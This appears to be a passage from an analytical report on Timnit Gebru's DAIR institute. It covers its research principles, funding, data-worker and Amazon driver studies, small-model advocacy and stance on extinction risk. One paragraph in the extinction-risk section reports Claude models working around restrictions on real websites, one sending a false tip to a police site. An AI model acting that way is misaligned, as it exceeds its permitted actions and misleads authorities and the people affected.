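Baker's case suggests that Google was somewhat more tolerant than this implies. In May 2021 Baker told Tech Brew (2021), on the record, that Google executives valued control and loyalty over contributions to AI ethics, and that hiring more ethics staff under those conditions was "posturing". Baker was still working there nine months later. Executives may have worried less about an engineer's public insult than about a critical paper by the head of a team.

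### Google's answer and other criticism

A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the company appreciated Hanna's and Baker's contributions and was expanding its work on responsible AI (*Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2022). The spokesperson added that Google wanted people of different views and backgrounds to be able to do their best work there. The statement did not address any of Hanna's and Baker's specific claims.

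Four months later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) carried further comment from Google, which had promised in May 2021 to double its AI ethics staff to 200. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", and called the review of research papers arbitrary, with the outcome depending heavily on the reviewer. Croak, who ran the division, said its teams were still growing, but Google would not give numbers or say whether it had changed the review process. Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, said bringing five or six teams together had given them a clearer mission and helped them produce Model Cards more automatically across the company.

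Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the division who had just been put on leave, thought Google was "heading in the right direction". He said YouTube and Safe Search staff sought ethics reviews, but most other product teams did not and were not required to. This supports part of Doshi's account, as well as Baker's complaint that ethics researchers had little power over products.

The letters drew less public criticism. In *Ex-researchers at Google accuse the company of being 'racialized'*, an article for the conservative outlet The Blaze, Garcia described Hanna as "tossing accusations" and quoted her most provocative lines, but did not dispute her evidence.

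### What "community-rooted" means

Hanna and Baker had worked under Gebru at Google, while others who joined DAIR came from very different jobs. By its first anniversary in December 2022, its fellows included a former Amazon delivery driver, an advocate for refugees and the founder of a translation start-up. With such varied backgrounds, the team needed to agree on what counted as good research, and Gebru wrote in a later anniversary post that this was one of DAIR's first tasks.

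From its first day, the institute had described its research as community-rooted, meaning done by or with the people a technology affects. Gebru contrasted this with "parachute science", in which outsiders collect what they need from a community, publish it and leave. In Fortune's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), she said that Sefala, DAIR's fellow, was not "studying some other community and swooping in".

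The idea also affects what researchers build. Gebru argued in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* (Communications of the ACM) that people in machine learning ask too early whether a method generalises, and so make things that work well for nobody. She preferred to do something useful in one place and let others adapt it. This approach still allows researchers to test whether a method generalises, as Sefala's team did with new provinces after choosing a South African problem. Hanna went further in *Timnit Gebru Is Building a Slow AI Movement* (IEEE Spectrum), saying that AI may not be what a community needs at all, in which case DAIR would have to be willing to recommend something else.

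### The seven principles

DAIR's research philosophy has seven principles. *Towards truly community-centered research*, an illustrated DAIR booklet with text by Baker, presents them as questions for researchers to ask themselves, and DAIR expects to keep revising them. Work on the dataset began before anyone wrote the principles down, but it gives a fair idea of what they involve.

| Principle | What it asks of researchers | In the dataset project |
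|---|---|---|
| Community | Let people with first-hand experience of a harm drive the work | Sefala came from a township |
| Trust and time | Build relationships that outlast one publication | Sefala began in 2018 and was still giving talks around South Africa in 2024 |
| Knowledge production | Take seriously what people know outside universities | Students and their relatives corrected the official land-use labels |
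| Redistribution | Share money, credit and opportunities with participants | Sefala received a fellowship and was first author |
| Accountability | Let communities and colleagues change the work | An online map lets people report a wrong label |
| Interrogating power | Study those who make decisions | The labels challenge a government category |
| Imagination | Think beyond existing systems | The authors hope to help desegregate neighbourhoods |

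The project does best on knowledge production. The students knew something the census had left out, and the paper states exactly how many of them had to agree to change a label. An outsider could repeat the procedure with other students and compare the results.

It is harder to judge how far the community drove the research. DAIR wrote in 2022 that Sefala and "others raised in townships" had labelled the images. The paper makes the weaker claim that the students grew up in the nine provinces and consulted people in townships. DAIR itself has asked how researchers might share a nationality with a community but not a class. Graduate students may know a township well and still want different things from the data than its current residents do. The paper doesn't show that those residents chose the research question.

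Redistribution should be easier to check, because payments leave records. One of DAIR's questions is how it compensates the people it works with, but the paper does not report whether the ten students were paid for going through 1,655 places each.

The principles can also conflict. DAIR asks whether its results are broadly accessible, and in February 2022 Sefala argued in TimesLIVE's *African software developers using artificial intelligence to fight inequality* that easily available data opens the way to better policy on housing and desegregation. But the researchers feared that insurers could use the dataset to charge poor areas more, lenders to refuse loans, and armies or police to pick targets. So although they called it publicly available, they released it only for non-commercial use, to people who filled in a request form. This is a sensible precaution, but it lets the researchers decide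 who may use information about other people's neighbourhoods.

DAIR also asks who mainly benefits from its work. It said the tools would let township residents argue for better services. The first institutional user that MIT Technology Review named, in January 2024, was the Human Sciences Research Council, a policy institute that was using the data to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Residents could gain a good deal from that, but they would depend on experts and officials to act for them.

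A principle like imagination is almost impossible to fail, and even the more concrete questions come with no standard for a good enough answer. DAIR deliberately chose questions over rules, and a rule that suited a South African mapping project might make little sense for a study of delivery drivers. The institute could still publish its answers. Gebru had already proposed "datasheets" that record how developers collected a dataset and what it is suitable for, and Sefala's dataset has one. A similar record of who chose the research question, who received money and who could object would let outsiders check whether DAIR follows much of its philosophy.

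## How the founding promises have fared, 2023 to 2026

At its launch, DAIR promised to be independent of Big Tech, to root its research in the communities it studied, and to show that people could build AI differently. It needed money to stay independent, and by late 2023 its launch grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations were running out.

### Who pays for DAIR now

In a December 2023 post for DAIR, Gebru returned to her worry that a funder might drop the institute over a stance it took. DAIR had just run that risk by being among the first technology organisations to put out a statement on the war in Gaza, which Gebru calls a genocide in the post, and by hosting an event for a protest movement that Google and Amazon employees had started. Gebru reported a few hostile articles but "nothing major". She hoped to try ways of diversifying DAIR's income over the next two years, and asked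 readers for tips as well as donations.

DAIR's main funders have continued to support it. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists an $800,000 grant in 2025, to last a year and ten months. Like the foundation's launch grant, it is not tied to one project, but it comes to about $436,000 a year, down from $500,000. In 2026 DAIR received another $500,000 to connect community-driven researchers. That grant came from Humanity AI, a fund set up by ten foundations. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Ford, MacArthur and Kapor among the ten, so at least three of DAIR's five launch funders still support it directly or through the pool.

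Gebru's fear had therefore not come true with those three. But the new money makes DAIR's funding less diversified than the number of funders suggests, since a quarrel with MacArthur could now endanger two grants. Another partner in the fund is Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Its money is close to the kind Gebru worried about in 2021, which came from technology billionaires, although eBay is very different from the companies DAIR usually criticises.

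DAIR also seems to have become a separate organisation between 2023 and 2025, as it had planned, though the exact date is unclear. The MacArthur Foundation describes the DAIR of its 2021 to 2023 grants as a project of DAIR's fiscal sponsor, Code for Science & Society. For 2025 it names DAIR itself, in Oakland, California, and mentions no sponsor. DAIR now has to do the administration that its sponsor used to do. It lists an operations lead, Mike Medow, who spent 16 years at an organisation that sponsors other people's projects.

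It is harder to tell whether DAIR's income has diversified, because its total budget and its income from individual donors are unclear. Other funders have supported particular projects. The German research ministry co-funded a study of data workers, and a Just Tech fellowship supported research on Amazon's drivers. These grants don't fund the rest of the institute, however, and there is no sign yet of the consulting income Gebru had planned on. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), an interview for Scientific American, she again called for research funding separate from corporations and the military. DAIR has kept its own funding separate from both largely by relying on foundations.

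Gebru also wants DAIR to stop renting computers from the companies it studies. In an interview with the AI Now Institute for India's 2026 AI summit, she said DAIR was building its own cluster, a kind of small data centre. DAIR estimates that a one-off $400,000 would buy computing power that costs almost $2 million a year to rent. It would save that much only if the machines were busy most of the time, because cloud customers can stop paying when a job is finished, while an owner has to pay for power and repairs regardless. DAIR plans to share the cluster with similar organisations, which should help, but $400,000 is still nearly as much as MacArthur's grant provides in a year.

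### Data workers as researchers

The two projects that best show what DAIR means by community-rooted research are both about labour. The first concerns data workers, the people who label data, moderate content or check outputs for AI systems and online platforms. In July 2024 DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, opened an online collection of studies by 15 data workers from Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Lebanon and Germany. According to the launch statement, Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Weizenbaum Institute launch the Data*, the workers were in charge of the questions, the methods and the form of the results. By 2025 the project had involved 25 workers, who produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports.

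The sociologist Milagros Miceli leads the project. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, trace the method to Karl Marx, who in 1880 put 100 questions to French workers on the ground that only they could fully describe their conditions. The modern version works roughly as follows:

1. The organisers recruit people who do data work and have some experience of organising colleagues. Each agrees to work 50 to 70 hours over two to three months.
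2. They train the recruits in research methods and pair each with an adviser. Each recruit chooses a question, interviews co-workers and manages a budget.
3. The recruits analyse what they have collected and choose a format. Local lawyers check every piece, because many of the workers have signed confidentiality agreements.
4. The workers publish under their own names or anonymously, and the organisers help them use the results in campaigns.

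The pay was €35 an hour, the rate for an entry-level researcher at a German university, and each person received between €1,750 and €2,450 in total. By DAIR's principle of redistribution, this is a clear improvement on the South African paper, which did not report any pay for its labellers.

Three moderators of Facebook and Instagram content in Germany adapted Marx's questionnaire and made a podcast. They named Meta and their employer, Telus Digital, and a producer distorted their voices. In Kenya, Botlhokwa Ranta interviewed migrant women who, like her, had moderated content for Meta through the outsourcing company Sama. Her illustrated booklet describes sexual violence and the women's dependence on work visas. While doing the research, she learned that some former colleagues were stranded in Nairobi without money or valid papers, and the project helped set up a fund that got 11 women new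 passports and tickets home. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, made an animated film with the help of other platform workers and later testified at the European Parliament.

Other pieces report unpaid work, insecurity and psychological harm. The project offers good evidence that these problems occur and how, and an outside academic would have struggled to get many of the interviews. But it can't show how common these problems are, because the organisers chose people who were already trying to change their workplaces, and contented or indifferent workers had little chance of being among the 25.

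Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that Ranta found the interviews traumatic and that the team brought in a therapist only after this became evident. They add that the organisers sometimes had to restructure a story to make it clear, which risked replacing the worker's voice with their own. The organisers were also much better off than most of the people they worked with, despite equal hourly pay.

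### Amazon's drivers

*Driven Down*, DAIR's 2025 report on Amazon delivery drivers, has a more conventional form, but its lead author, Adrienne Williams, is a former Amazon driver. Her co-authors were Hanna and Sandra Barcenas, according to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of a podcast that Hanna hosts with Emily Bender. The report combines in-depth interviews with Williams's own experience.

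Most of these drivers work for contractors that hire, manage and dismiss them, but Amazon controls much of the job through phone apps, sensors and AI cameras in the vans. Wilkins explains in *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire* that a contractor can lose payments or its whole contract if its drivers score badly, so it has good reason to act on the scores even when it doubts them.

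One driver, whom the report calls Pablo, braked hard because a lorry was coming towards him in his own lane. The camera footage supported his account, but a separate app that rates driving cut his score from 850 to about 650, and his manager did not know how to restore it. Another driver said the cameras pushed her to brake sharply at yellow lights, whatever was behind her. A third, Johnny, lost his job after a faulty sensor recorded seven seat-belt violations. He also said Amazon had sent him into an area with an active wildfire.

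On wages, the report argues that monitoring creates unpaid work. Just Tech's *Adrienne Williams* cites the compulsory "homework" given to drivers after an alleged mistake. A slide on DAIR's *Worker surveillance and wage theft* estimates losses of $1,875 to $7,800 from one driving app and $2,500 to $2,600 from team meetings, presumably per driver per year. The app estimate is best read as rough, because its upper end is more than four times its lower end.

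*Amazon Drives Low Wages*, by the Shift Project, a research group at Harvard, offers independent evidence that the monitoring is widespread. It found that 60% of Amazon drivers and warehouse workers said technology tracked their speed and performance, far more than at UPS or FedEx. A third of the drivers could not cover their utility bills. These figures make DAIR's account more credible, but they do not test its claims about faulty penalties or stolen wages. Amazon says the cameras are there for safety. Interviews cannot show whether they prevent crashes across the fleet, which would require accident records that Amazon and its contractors hold.

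DAIR wants Amazon to take direct responsibility for the drivers and to cut surveillance sharply. It also wants humans to check routes and customer complaints, and it wants drivers to be able to report dangerous customers without penalty. Most of these proposals would make sense even if the cameras did reduce accidents.

### Research that takes sides

Both projects are open to the objection that DAIR mixes advocacy with research. It recruits organisers to study exploitation, then uses the results in its campaigns. The subtitle of *Driven Down* accuses Amazon of stealing wages. Readers who don't already agree may reasonably wonder whether DAIR would publish a finding that helped Amazon.

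DAIR accepts part of this. Miceli and colleagues call research "a political act" and argue that choices of method are never neutral. They say that workers know things outsiders miss, and that a researcher who collects that knowledge and leaves has also made a political choice. One participant favoured free-market policies and criticised socialism, which led the team to ask whether it had assumed that workers would share its politics. The team reports that it has not resolved this problem.

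An open commitment is a good answer to anyone who thinks corporate or university research has no interests behind it. It is a weaker answer to doubts about the evidence, because it shows readers where a bias may lie but doesn't remove it. The detail about Pablo's camera is encouraging, since it shows a surveillance device helping a driver. Surveys by researchers outside the campaign would do more to address possible bias, as would asking drivers who left on good terms.

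### Many small models or one giant one

DAIR's third promise was a different kind of technology. At its launch, the institute had planned to study violent posts about the war in Ethiopia. To do so, the team first had to build tools for Tigrinya, Gebru's mother tongue, and this began its work on language. Gebru told Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, that people kept asking her why such a small language deserved the effort, and that she came to think its speakers should not have to justify wanting what others had. She also thought of her grandmother, who could not read or write. Technology companies usually expect people like her grandmother to become literate first, but Gebru would design technology they could use without reading or writing.

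Gebru argues more broadly for many small models, each built for one task, rather than one giant model meant to do everything. She gave the AI Now Institute engineering and economic arguments for this approach.

The engineering argument is that a narrow task can be checked. A speech recogniser should return the words spoken, so a tester can tell when it is wrong. Testers can't list every case for a chatbot, because it accepts almost any request and can return almost anything. Gebru's example of what goes wrong is Whisper, an OpenAI speech system that doctors have used for patient notes and that sometimes invents whole sentences. The example is slightly awkward because Whisper only transcribes and translates. Its invented sentences probably come more from the way it generates text than from any attempt to do everything.

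Gebru's economic argument is that the profits from a language's technology should go mainly to its speakers. Her chief example is Lesan, a company that translates between Amharic, Tigrinya and English. Its co-founder, Asmelash Teka Hadgu, is a part-time fellow at DAIR. In 2022 Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a single model for 200 languages, 55 of them African. According to Gebru, potential investors then told small companies like Lesan to close, saying Facebook had solved the problem, while customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. She proposes that such companies form a federation to share data and offer customers a single interface, while each continues to work on the languages it knows.

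In *Lesan*, Hadgu and colleagues (2021) reported a human evaluation in which their system beat Google Translate and Microsoft Translator. Gebru wrote in December 2023 that Hadgu had shown that organisations like his outperform Big Tech's single-model approach, but the post gives no scores. The 2021 comparison came from the company itself. Both claims also predate several generations of general models, so the 2021 result is little guide to whether Lesan's small model translates better than Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A useful test would have Tigrinya speakers rate translations of new texts without knowing which system produced them.

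Large models have a technical advantage here, since what they learn from one language can help with a related one that has less text. Small companies may have cleaner data and a better sense of which mistakes are dangerous. Even if Lesan's average quality were lower, Gebru's point about who earns the money would still hold, but investors would probably care less about it.

### Extinction risk and "faulty, unreliable systems"

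The same suspicion of giant models underlies DAIR's position on extinction risk, the idea that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In her 2023 post, Gebru contrasted the "real harms" of AI with "imagined" existential risks. She returned to the subject on 1 October 2026 in an interview with the news programme Democracy Now!. Its *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) summarises her argument that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and escape liability under existing laws. She called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

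Researchers who take both kinds of risk seriously reply that concern about one need not take attention from the other, and some evidence supports them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. *Whose Safety?* found that ethics papers kept their share at AI conferences while safety research grew. Neither study measured how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money, where distraction would matter most to DAIR.

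A company can also exaggerate a real danger for its own benefit. Gebru's argument about motives is a reason to distrust a chief executive's account of the risk and to want rules written by someone else. But it isn't evidence of how large the risk is, and many people who worry about the risk have no AI product to sell.

Both camps worry about unreliability. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. Fortune reported that one of them had sent a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders. DAIR could fairly call this a faulty product causing trouble today. A safety researcher would add that the same fault becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable.

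AI systems have grown much more capable, which makes Gebru's description of them badly incomplete. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how, in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% in November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

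"Unreliable" is still accurate. That model fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The best five answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeats and close variants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task from its own work. Hospitals and courts have good reason to care about the worst answers, as Gebru does. But describing these systems only as faulty leaves out their ability to prove new theorems.

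### Gebru and the institute

Gebru gave the October interview shortly after winning a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel", for investigating the harms and hype around AI. She had appeared on the same programme in August, in a segment named after her book, *Deep Unlearning*. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) introduces DAIR as a group of "academics, activists and engineers". Right Livelihood treats this mixture as a strength, while critics of DAIR's advocacy consider it a problem.

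Gebru was still DAIR's executive director in 2026, and its staff page lists Hanna as director of research. The award went to Gebru personally, and much of the press attention still goes to her, although others led both labour projects. Her reputation probably helps DAIR raise money. It also gives funders another reason to worry if she leaves, and makes it harder for the institute to show that its work would continue without her.
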